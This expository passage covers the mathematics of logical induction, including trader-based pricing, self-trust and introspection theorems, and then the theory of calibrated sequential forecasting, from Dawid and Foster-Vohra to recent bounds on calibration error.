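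A diagonal argument that uses only one coherence rule shows how such an error arises. The rule is that if a sentence with limiting probability 1 refutes φ, then φ has limiting probability 0. Let Mₙ(φ) be the program's nth estimate of the probability of φ, and let Z be a sentence equivalent to "for every k ≥ 1, there is an n > k with Mₙ(Z) < 1/k".

1. Suppose Z is false. Then for some k, every estimate of Z after the kth is at least 1/k, so the limit is at least 1/k.
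2. The statement that all those estimates are at least 1/k is a true Π₁ statement, so its probability tends to 1. It refutes Z, so by the rule the limiting probability of Z is 0, which contradicts step 1.
3. So Z is true. Its estimates therefore keep falling below 1/k for larger and larger k, and since they converge, they converge to 0.

Z is a true Π₂ statement not much longer than the program's text. If PA is sound, it doesn't refute Z, so the program ends up dogmatic about a true statement. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe Sawin and Demski's theorem as a conflict between computable approximation, learning general claims, non-dogmatism and a very weak form of coherence.

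How much this matters depends on which truths the program gets wrong. Z is an artificial sentence about the program's own estimates, much like the true sentence in *Meditations* to which a reasoner had to give probability 0. The argument doesn't show that the program would get the twin prime conjecture wrong, but it doesn't rule out errors in ordinary mathematics either. Demski's prior avoids the error by leaving some true general claims uncertain, however many of their instances it is given.

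The table lists what each approach drops or weakens and the complexity it reaches.

| Approach | Requirement dropped or weakened | Complexity reached |
|---|---|---|
| Gaifman and Snir, for all sentences | Computability | Not definable in arithmetic |
| Gaifman and Snir, for elementary sentences only | Computability for sentences of arithmetic | Computable in simple cases, such as a fair coin |
| Mercier and colleagues | Gaifman condition; truth becomes provability | Limit-computable |
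| Demski, starting from PA | Gaifman condition; truth becomes provability | Limit-computable, with no dogmatism |
| Certainty about all true Π₁ statements | Most of coherence, and non-dogmatism | Limit-computable |
| Eisenstat's variant, before updating | Coherence, except for "and", "or" and "not" | Computable |

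## Logical induction: probabilities that become coherent over time

A reasoner whose beliefs become coherent in the limit can still believe almost anything before then. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a requirement that would constrain these earlier beliefs and that a program could meet.

Garrabrant and colleagues arrived at their requirement by weakening an old argument for coherence. A bookmaker can offer an incoherent reasoner a Dutch book, which is a set of bets on which the reasoner loses money whatever happens. But as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so a reasoner who is safe from every Dutch book must know all logical facts. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only betting schemes that a program can work out quickly, and they allow the reasoner to lose some money. They require only that no such scheme can make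 unlimited profit at bounded risk.

### Prices and traders

On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices. A price of $0.75 therefore represents a probability of 75%. A program computes the prices, which are exact fractions.

A "deductive process" slowly releases theorems. The usual example is the list Dₙ of everything that PA can prove in at most n symbols. A plausible world on day n is any way of marking all sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Many of these worlds contradict PA in ways that Dₙ does not yet rule out.

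A trader is a program that outputs an order on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The order gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a formula in the prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader might buy φ and sell "not not φ" in proportion to the gap between their prices. This trader can profit whatever φ means. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't make the order jump.

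In each plausible world, a trader's net worth is its cash plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence that is true there. The trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence is proved on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents on every share it buys from then on.

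A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total, and once the theorem appears, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every deductive process. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short presentation of the theory, calls the criterion a partial solution to the problem of reasoners who don't know all the consequences of what they know.

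### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm first handles a single trader whose order for the day it can read. It must find prices at which this order can't make money, even though the order depends on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then limits the result to between 0 and 1.

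The rule is continuous because the trader's order is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so the trader can't make a profit in any world.

For example, suppose a trader buys 0.5 − x shares of a sentence at price x, and so sells when x is above 0.5. The fixed point is 0.5. Orders have to be continuous because otherwise there may be no fixed point. If the trader instead bought one share at any price below 0.5 and sold one share at any other price, the rule would send every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so no price would be a fixed point.

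The exact fixed point may include prices that are not fractions, so on day n the program tries lists of fractions until it finds prices that let the trader gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The trader's gains over all days add up to at most $1.

The algorithm handles all traders at once by combining them into a single firm. One trader's losses could ruin the firm, so each trader gets a budget. If a trader's budget is b dollars, the algorithm scales down any order that could take its losses past b in a plausible world, and stops the trader if its losses reach b. A trader that never risks that much is unaffected.

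A program can list every efficient trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. The firm includes the kth trader on the list with every budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, and multiplies that trader's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Only the first n traders take part on day n. A program can still compute the firm's order despite the infinitely many budgets, because budgets beyond some size don't change a trader's orders, and the terms for those budgets add up to a simple total.

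Suppose one of these traders could make unlimited profit at bounded risk. The firm would then make unlimited profit too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's portfolio and its other members can lose at most $2 in total. But the firm is a single trader, and the algorithm reads its orders before setting prices, which keeps the firm's profit below $1. Therefore no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

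### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

The criterion is stated only in terms of money, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many kinds of good reasoning from it. They typically do this by describing a trader who would get rich if the prices lacked some good property.

Suppose a program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove that it always does, and prg takes enormously long to run. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is a theorem of PA, because PA can verify a record of the run. The proofs are extremely long, but the sentences are easy to write down. By the provability induction theorem, Pₙ(φₙ) therefore tends to 1, as it does for any sequence of theorems that a program can generate efficiently.

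To prove this, suppose that for some ε > 0 the price of φₙ on day n is below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. Consider a trader that buys r(1 − s) shares of φₙ on day n, where s is the number of shares it already has open. A share is open until the trader has confirmed that the deductive process has proved the share's sentence. The factor r is 0 at prices above 1 − ε/2, rises steadily as the price falls, and reaches 1 at 1 − ε.

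1. The trader is efficient. Confirming a proof may be slow, so each day it spends a limited number of steps on each check and treats a share as open until a check succeeds. Every check succeeds eventually, because every φₙ is a theorem.
2. Its risk is bounded. At most one share is ever open, so the open shares can lose at most $1. Every other share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds and cost at most 1 − ε/2. If the trader has bought N shares in total, its net worth is at least Nε/2 − 1.
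3. It never stops buying. If N stayed finite, then from some day on all later purchases would add up to less than half a share. The trader would eventually confirm all the earlier shares, leaving less than half a share open. On the next day with a price below 1 − ε, it would buy more than half a share, which is a contradiction.
4. So N grows without limit, and the trader exploits the prices. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price is below 1 − ε on only finitely many days.

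Even if the proof of φₙ doesn't appear until day 2ⁿ, the inductor is confident in φₙ by day n once n is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to G. H. Hardy, who could have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. The inductor also learns to believe two new theorems a day, as splitting the sequence into odd and even terms shows, and a similar argument works for any polynomial rate.

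A similar argument applies to sentences that look random. If no efficient method can predict very remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits further and further out. If the price kept falling to 9 cents, a trader could buy shares at that price and earn an average of about a cent on each.

### Where the prices settle

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price. The limiting prices, written P∞, are coherent with PA. If A and B were mutually exclusive but "A or B" stayed 5 cents cheaper than A and B combined, a trader could buy "A or B", sell A and B, and gain 5 cents every day.

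On a given day, the probabilities may be badly incoherent. An inductor that hasn't yet learned that "A and B" implies B might assign 0.12 to "A and B" and 0.01 to B, which would make the conditional probability of A given B equal to 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 1 and prove that the resulting conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for PA with B added as an axiom.

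A sentence's price tends to 0 only if PA refutes the sentence. If the price of an unrefuted sentence tended to 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but its plausible net worth would have no upper bound, because some plausible world always makes the sentence true. By the same reasoning with sales instead of purchases, a sentence's price tends to 1 only if PA proves the sentence.

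The inductor's probability for "PA is consistent" therefore stays away from 0 and 1. No coherent limit-computable assignment can give probability 1 to every true Π₁ statement, and this is one of the exceptions for the inductor. It does learn bounded versions of the statement. For any computable function f, its probability on day n for "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. Likewise, if a program never halts and PA can't prove it, the inductor never becomes certain that the program runs forever, but its probability on day n that the program halts within f(n) steps tends to 0.

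P∞ can also be used to predict ordinary data. We can add new symbols about which PA proves nothing and let them stand for a sequence of 0s and 1s. P∞ then gives every finite string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. P∞ is limit-computable but, like every coherent assignment, not computable.

An inductor is also calibrated, with some qualifications, on sentences that PA eventually proves or disproves. Among the sentences φₙ in an efficiently generated sequence that it gives a probability of around 80% on day n, the proportion that are true tends to about 80%, if it converges. It might not converge. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, and each cluster is either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can calculate in time. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each sentence, but it looks badly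 wrong after a billion true ones in a row. In general, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the proportion keeps returning close to the assigned probabilities. If the inductor can learn whether each sentence is true before it assigns a probability to the next, its average error tends to zero.

### A sentence about its own price

Because PA can describe programs, it can describe the inductor's own prices. The introspection theorem covers an efficiently generated sequence of sentences φₙ, with bounds aₙ and bₙ that may depend continuously on the prices so far. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero such that:

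- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the price on day n of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the interval from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, that price is below εₙ.

Christiano and colleagues' reflection principle required complete certainty about every open interval, but nobody could compute the probabilities. A logical inductor is slightly unsure, and may be very unsure near the ends of the interval, but a program computes its prices.

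Now let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.5", so χₙ is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. PA can prove or disprove χₙ by calculating the price, though this may take far longer than a day. If the price were below 0.5 − ε on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could buy shares for less than 50 cents that later prove to be worth $1, keeping at most one share open at a time. If the price were above 0.5 + ε on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares that later prove worthless. So Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.5.

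The price of χₙ has to fall slightly below 0.5 on some days and not on others, so that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about a half. If the price were exactly 0.5 every day, every χₙ would be false, and a trader could make 50 cents on each share it sold. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. As the time approaches, your confidence has to stay so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read it as below 80%.

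After day n, χₙ is no longer paradoxical. It describes a number that a program can calculate, and the price of χₙ goes to 0 or 1 when the calculation finishes.

The sentence also shows that a logical inductor must be slower than the traders that it prevents from exploiting it. If an efficient trader could calculate Pₙ(χₙ) on day n, it could tell whether χₙ was true, then buy the true sentences below 50 cents and sell the false ones at 50 cents or more. A logical inductor that no polynomial-time trader can exploit therefore cannot run in polynomial time itself. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their method also works with weaker traders, such as those limited to linear time, and would then produce a faster but "dumber" inductor.

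### Trusting tomorrow's prices

The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's expectation on day n of its own price on a later day f(n). The function f must satisfy f(n) > n, and some program must compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Let φₙ be an efficiently generated sequence of sentences, and qₙ the price of φₙ on day f(n). Let pₙ be thresholds between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices up to day n, and let δₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions.

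Define Sₙ to be 0 if qₙ ≤ pₙ, 1 if qₙ > pₙ + δₙ, and (qₙ − pₙ)/δₙ in between. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, let Eₙ(X) be the average of the day-n prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n", which approximates the expected value of X. Finally, let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it's false. The theorem is

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Sₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Sₙ),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to zero as n grows.

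If Sₙ were a yes-or-no event, dividing by its probability would give a familiar kind of trust. Supposing that I'll give φ a probability above 0.95 tomorrow, I should give it at least about 0.95 today, even if φ looks unlikely today without that supposition.

A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let φₙ be "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so today's inductor shouldn't defer to the later one. With the gradual threshold and pₙ = 0.5, the left side is close to 0 because φₙ is false whenever Sₙ is positive. By the theorem, Eₙ(Sₙ) must also tend to 0, so the inductor expects the later price to exceed 0.5 by a negligible amount, if at all. The inductor can trust its later beliefs in general and still have a more accurate belief now about a paradoxical sentence.

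This is progress on the Löbian obstacle. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that whatever its successor proves is true. The inductor has comparable confidence in its later self without becoming inconsistent. It learns this confidence because some trader could exploit any lasting failure of self-trust.

The theorem does not yield an agent that can safely hand over control. It covers later prices from the same program, given the same deductive process, but a newly built successor may have a different program and different evidence. It also covers an infinite sequence of sentences, with no bound on how long the errors remain large, whereas an agent may hand over control only once. And if the inductor's probability of a high later price tends to zero, so do both sides of the inequality, and the theorem guarantees nothing about how far the inductor should trust such a price.

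A version of the button problem also remains. Suppose nobody ever presses the button, but PA can't prove that nobody will. A logical inductor's probability that someone eventually presses it then converges to a value above 0, while its probability on day n that someone presses it within f(n) steps tends to 0 for every computable f. An agent that didn't care when the button was pressed could still see some value in waiting.

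A logical inductor's most basic limitation is that it has beliefs but makes no choices. To choose, an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each action. If the agent is a deterministic program, PA can eventually refute the claim that it takes an action it doesn't take. The inductor's probability for that claim then converges to 0, and the theorems don't guarantee sensible probabilities conditional on it. Garrabrant and colleagues expect the conditional probabilities to be reasonable while the refutation is still far off, but they have no proof.

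### From prices to choices

Even without a full theory of choice, a probability can be more useful than a search for proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that a program that searches for a proof of its opponent's cooperation gets only a yes-or-no result: whether it found one. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the claim "my opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search continues.

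*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead. For each decision in a sequence, the agent picks an option, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick, so the agent doesn't need beliefs about them.

Hypotheses take the place of traders, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The criterion requires, first, that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent estimates, the agent must justify rejecting it by testing it. The agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation on infinitely many test occasions and keeps a running total of the rewards minus the promises. On the occasions when the agent rejects the hypothesis,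 this total must tend to minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion for all hypotheses that a program can compute within a given time limit.

One of their examples turns Contrary into a decision. Option A pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would have to know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option. The new criterion avoids the contradiction as follows:

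1. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends A and promises 1/2. It always keeps its promise, so its running total is 0 on any set of tests.
2. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some point on the agent's own estimate is at least 1/2.
3. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, its average reward must be at least 1/2 in the limit.
4. Choosing A pays 1/2 and actually choosing B always pays 0. So the agent chooses A on all but a vanishing fraction of occasions.

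The agent can learn to bet on binary digits of π by the same method. When it is offered a choice between a sure payment x and the value of a remote digit, it learns to take the digit if x is below 1/2 and the payment if x is above 1/2, provided that it can't predict the digits.

The agent avoids the problem of actions it doesn't take by continuing to try them forever. This works for bets and repeated games, but an agent can't hand over control for good and then go back to try the alternative. The theory also requires the agent to learn only which action gives the highest immediate reward, while the main consequences of building a successor come later.

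### What a guarantee in the limit is worth

Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities useless to finite reasoners. Statisticians rely on limits all the time, and Mercier and colleagues agree that it's too quick to dismiss limits with John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. But a scientist who applies a large-sample theorem to a finite experiment usually knows something about how quickly the error shrinks, whereas nobody can say how much computing is enough for a limit-computable probability.

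They don't discuss logical induction. Their argument applies directly to P∞, which no program can compute, but less directly to the daily prices, which are the inductor's actual beliefs and which a program computes exactly. Provability induction describes those prices before the inductor has the proofs.

Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that "learns *logically*". They suggest allowing worlds that may be inconsistent, and requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" can conclude B. The plausible worlds of logical induction fit this description well. Many of them are inconsistent with PA, but B is true in every one where A and "A implies B" are true. Logical induction therefore seems at least a candidate for the middle ground they are looking for.

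Their complaint about rates still stands, however, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no better algorithm could fix this. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every ε, a deadline after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then search for a proof of φ and for a missed deadline at the same time. If φ is a theorem, only the search for a proof succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, so it eventually misses a deadline for some small ε. This would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. The same problem arises for sequences of theorems, since a sequence may repeat one sentence.

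The construction does limit how many dollars each trader can have made by any given day. The firm gains less than $1 and its other members together lose at most $2, so the kth trader with a budget of b dollars never makes more than 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144. Like the bound on the loss of Solomonoff's method, this limit can't be converted into a length of time, because the trader that buys underpriced theorems may have to wait a very long time for one proof before it can buy again.

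For most traders the bound is also extremely large. If the list is ordered by length, a trader with a 100-bit program comes after more than 10³⁰ others, and it doesn't start trading until the day that matches its place on the list. Each day's computation is enormous too, because the algorithm finds prices by brute force and checks them against every combination of truth values for the sentences in play. With 300 sentences, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

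*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, identifies two things the theory needs before it can predict how real reasoners behave. One is an upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can do, since the theorems only describe what an inductor will eventually achieve. The other is a usable estimate of how much computing each task takes. The proof about deadlines rules out such estimates for arbitrary theorems, but does not settle whether they exist for narrower classes of sentences.

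Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend anyone to run their algorithm. They compare it to Solomonoff's method, whose basic idea statisticians often use in practice. They propose trying a practical version of their own idea by choosing a narrow subject and a small collection of very fast traders, using standard numerical methods to find approximately stable prices, and checking whether those prices come to follow logical patterns.

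## Forecasting an outcome that reacts to the forecast

The sentence χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Statisticians met the same difficulty in the 1980s in forecasting rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

To measure how far a record falls short of this, let n(p) be the number of days the forecaster announced p, and m(p) the number of those days it rained. The total calibration error is the sum of |m(p) − p · n(p)| over all announced values of p, and the average error is that total divided by the number of days. If it rained on 9 of the 20 days given a 30% chance, those days add |9 − 6| = 3 to the total.

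A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One always says 50%, while the other says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, so calibration looks easy to achieve.

### Rain that defies the forecast

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run. But this certainty comes from the forecaster's own prior, and the actual weather may not match that prior. Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

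*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) confirmed that a forecaster can't always be calibrated when the outcome reacts to the forecast. Suppose an imagined opponent, called nature, sees the forecast x and sets the probability of rain to x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and to 1 − x otherwise. After a forecast of 30% the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 80% it is 20%. No value of x equals the resulting chance, so the forecaster can't be calibrated.

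In the same year, Dawid gave a deterministic rule under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster might try to learn from experience by announcing (rainy days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2), rounded to the nearest 10%. The first eight forecasts would then be 50%, 30%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 40%, and it would rain on every second day.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days expected | Rainy days observed | Error |
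|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The total error is 4.5, or about 0.56 a day. Other deterministic forecasters can't do much better. If we write 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, every forecast misses the outcome by at least 1/2. Misses for the same forecast value are all in the same direction, so they never cancel, and the average error is at least 1/2 however long the record is.

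Under Oakes's rule, a forecaster who always says 51% would see rain on about 49% of days, an average error of only 0.02. A requirement that tolerates small errors could therefore be met under Oakes's rule, but not under Dawid's.

Dawid's rule produces nearly the same sequence as the one that defeats Putnam's predictor. But calibration is supposed to hold on every sequence, not only on those that a program could print, so Dawid's rule also defeats a forecaster with unlimited computing power. A second forecaster who knew the rule and heard the first one's announcement could predict the rain perfectly.

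### Drawing the forecast at random

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against nature, which the forecaster can win only by randomising. Nature may know the forecaster's method, the whole record so far and the probability of each possible forecast today, but must choose today's weather before seeing which forecast is drawn. This restriction wouldn't help a deterministic forecaster, because nature could work out the next forecast from the method and the record. The forecaster also needs to be calibrated only in the long run and to within a small error.

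Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021) gives a simpler procedure than the original. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. For each value x, the error e(x) is the proportion of rainy days among the days given forecast x, minus x, or 0 if the forecaster hasn't used x yet. If some value has an error of 0, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise e(0) is positive and e(1) is negative, so there must be two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive error and the higher has a negative one. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors, and announces it.

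For example, if N = 5, the forecasts are multiples of 20%. Suppose it has rained on 7 of the 10 days given 40% and on 10 of the 20 days given 60%, and that no value on the grid has an error of 0. The errors of these two neighbours are +0.3 and −0.1, so the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/4 and 60% with probability 3/4. Today's miss is the outcome minus the forecast. Its product with the old error is positive if the miss adds to that error and negative if it offsets it.

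| Forecast drawn | Probability | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1/4 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12 |
| 60% | 3/4 | −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04 | −0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.06 |
| Average | | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The average is the same for rain and sunshine, so nature cannot change it by choosing the weather. If nature could see the draw first, it would choose rain after 40% and sunshine after 60%, and the average would be 0.09.

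To see why the procedure works over many days, let X be the sum of n(x) · e(x)² over all values x on the grid.

1. Announcing x changes X by 2 · e(x) · miss − e(x)², plus a remainder of at most 1/n(x), where n(x) includes today. For each value on the grid, the remainders add up to roughly the logarithm of the number of days, so they hardly matter in the long run.
2. With the forecaster's odds, the average of 2 · e(x) · miss is the average of |e(x)|/N, whatever the weather. In the example, both are 0.03.
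3. The quantity |e|/N − e² is never more than 1/(4N²). Apart from the remainders, X therefore grows by at most 1/(4N²) a day on average.
4. The square of the average calibration error is at most X divided by the number of days. In the long run, the expected average error is therefore at most 1/(2N).

For N = 5 the limit is 0.1, and for N = 100 it is 0.005. No forecaster restricted to the same grid can guarantee a smaller error. For example, if it rains each day with a probability of 10%, independently of other days, the nearest forecasts on the N = 5 grid are 0% and 20%, and both are wrong by 10 percentage points.

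*Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) credits Sergiu Hart with another proof, which shows that a suitable forecaster exists without describing one. If nature had to reveal its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could calculate the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest value on the grid. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game like this, the order in which the two sides commit to random strategies doesn't matter. So a single randomised forecaster can guarantee the same result against every strategy of nature, without seeing the strategy first.

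A forecaster can also avoid randomising if we relax the definition of calibration. The usual definition treats days given 49% and days given 50% separately. Foster and Hart's "continuous calibration" pools days with similar forecasts, giving a day less weight the further its forecast is from the value being checked. Facing Dawid's rule, a forecaster could alternate between 49% and 50%. It would rain after every 49% and never after 50%, but the pooled forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated.

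Foster and Hart use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some deterministic forecaster is continuously calibrated on every sequence. The theorem needs continuity, as it does for the traders' orders in logical induction. The guarantee holds even if Nature sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

### How fast the error shrinks

The theorems about logical inductors give no bound on how long convergence takes, but mathematicians have worked out explicit rates for calibration. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) explains the classical rate over T days as a trade-off in choosing m, the number of values on the grid. Rounding contributes a total error of about T/m, and chance variation in the weather contributes about √(mT). These are equal when m is about T^(1/3), which makes the total error about T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, a forecaster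 would use about 100 values for a million days and have a total error of 10,000, or 0.01 a day.

A simple lower bound comes from the case where each day's weather is determined by a fair coin flip. The number of rainy days then typically differs from T/2 by an amount proportional to √T, and no forecaster can predict the direction. Nobody improved on either bound for two decades.

Better lower bounds are hard to prove because a forecaster can cancel old errors by making dishonest forecasts. In a version of an example from Qiao and Valiant, a coin flip determines whether it rains on each of the first 100 days, after which everyone knows that 100 wet days and then 100 dry days will follow. Suppose the forecaster says 50% for the first 100 days and it rains on only 44 of them, 6 fewer than forecast. An honest forecaster would then switch to 100% and keep a calibration error of 6. A dishonest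 forecaster can say 50% for 12 more days, which brings the record at 50% to 56 rainy days out of 112, and then switch to 100% and later to 0%, for an error of zero.

Qiao and Valiant's adversary makes such repairs difficult. If it has rained too often on days with a 50% forecast, the adversary raises the chance of rain to 75%, so further forecasts of 50% tend to increase the error. This strategy forces a total error of order T^0.528.

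Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, improved both bounds by studying a two-player game on a row of cells, each representing a possible forecast. The first player points to an empty cell. The second may then erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, and must put a plus or a minus in the cell. A minus represents a forecast after which it has rained less often than predicted. If rain becomes more likely than that forecast, the forecaster can repair the error by announcing the same value again, which is why the second player may erase minus signs to the left. The signs remaining at the end represent errors that the forecaster didn't repair.

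Dagan and colleagues found a way for the second player to keep the number of signs low and used it to construct a forecaster whose error grows more slowly than T^(2/3). They also proved that some adversaries force an error of order T^0.54389, even without reacting to the forecasts actually announced. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294.

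The best possible exponent therefore lies between about 0.544 and 0.663. For a million days, again ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 1,800 and 9,500. Halving the average error would take about 4.6 times as many days at the lower exponent and about 7.8 times as many at the higher one. The first proofs that T^(2/3) can be beaten showed only that such a forecaster exists. Zhang then gave an algorithm that beats T^(2/3) and runs in roughly T^3.5 steps, which is still about 10²¹ steps for a million days.

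Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that if we pool similar forecasts, the best achievable total error over T days is of order √T. They also describe an earlier deterministic method whose forecasts would need adjusting by a total of at most 2√T + 1 to become perfectly calibrated. This bound includes all constants, so for a million days the total adjustment is at most 2,001, or about 0.2 percentage points a day.

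The task is harder when forecasters must also be calibrated within separate groups of cases. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the groups may depend on the forecasts, three groups are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3).

### Passing the test without knowing anything

The randomised procedure doesn't use a barometer or a weather map. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it repairs the record of past forecasts and makes no real prediction about tomorrow. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) acknowledge that, as a result, their own criterion can't distinguish someone who knows nothing about meteorology from someone who knows the true chance of rain every day.

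We could make the test stricter by requiring calibration on odd and even days separately. This would expose the forecaster who always says 50% when it rains every other day, but not when two dry days alternate with two wet ones. We could add a check for days that follow two dry ones, and so on. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomised forecaster can pass any countable collection of such checks, including the collection of all checks a program could carry out, on every sequence.

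Sandroni proved a more general theorem in the same year. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and anyone who announces the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing. Then a forecaster who knows the test but knows nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather turns out to be. The proof uses the minimax argument again. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could pass by announcing the true probabilities, so some randomised forecaster can pass without knowing it.

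One response is to let the test run forever, so that it can fail a forecaster after finitely many days but never finally pass one. Olszewski and Sandroni found such a test that ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing. However, it may take an extremely long time to fail them, and it depends on what they would have forecast if the weather had been different. If the test can use only the forecasts they actually made, ignorant forecasters can once again pass.

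A more practical response is to use limits on computing power. Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that reads the weather record as an encoded large number followed by its factors. The test fails any forecaster who didn't give a high probability to the correct factors when they appeared. To pass without knowing how nature produces the sequence, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which probably takes far more computation than running the test. Foster and Vohra conclude that we should be suspicious when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

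We could also compare forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of the forecasters knows them, they can all produce false forecasts that pass such a comparison, even without coordinating. Scoring rules that reward accuracy as well as calibration also help compare forecasters. For example, a rule that averages the squared errors gives the two forecasters in the every-other-day example penalties of 0.25 and 0. But we can't tell from a penalty of 0.25 alone whether the forecaster is ignorant or the weather is as random as a coin toss.

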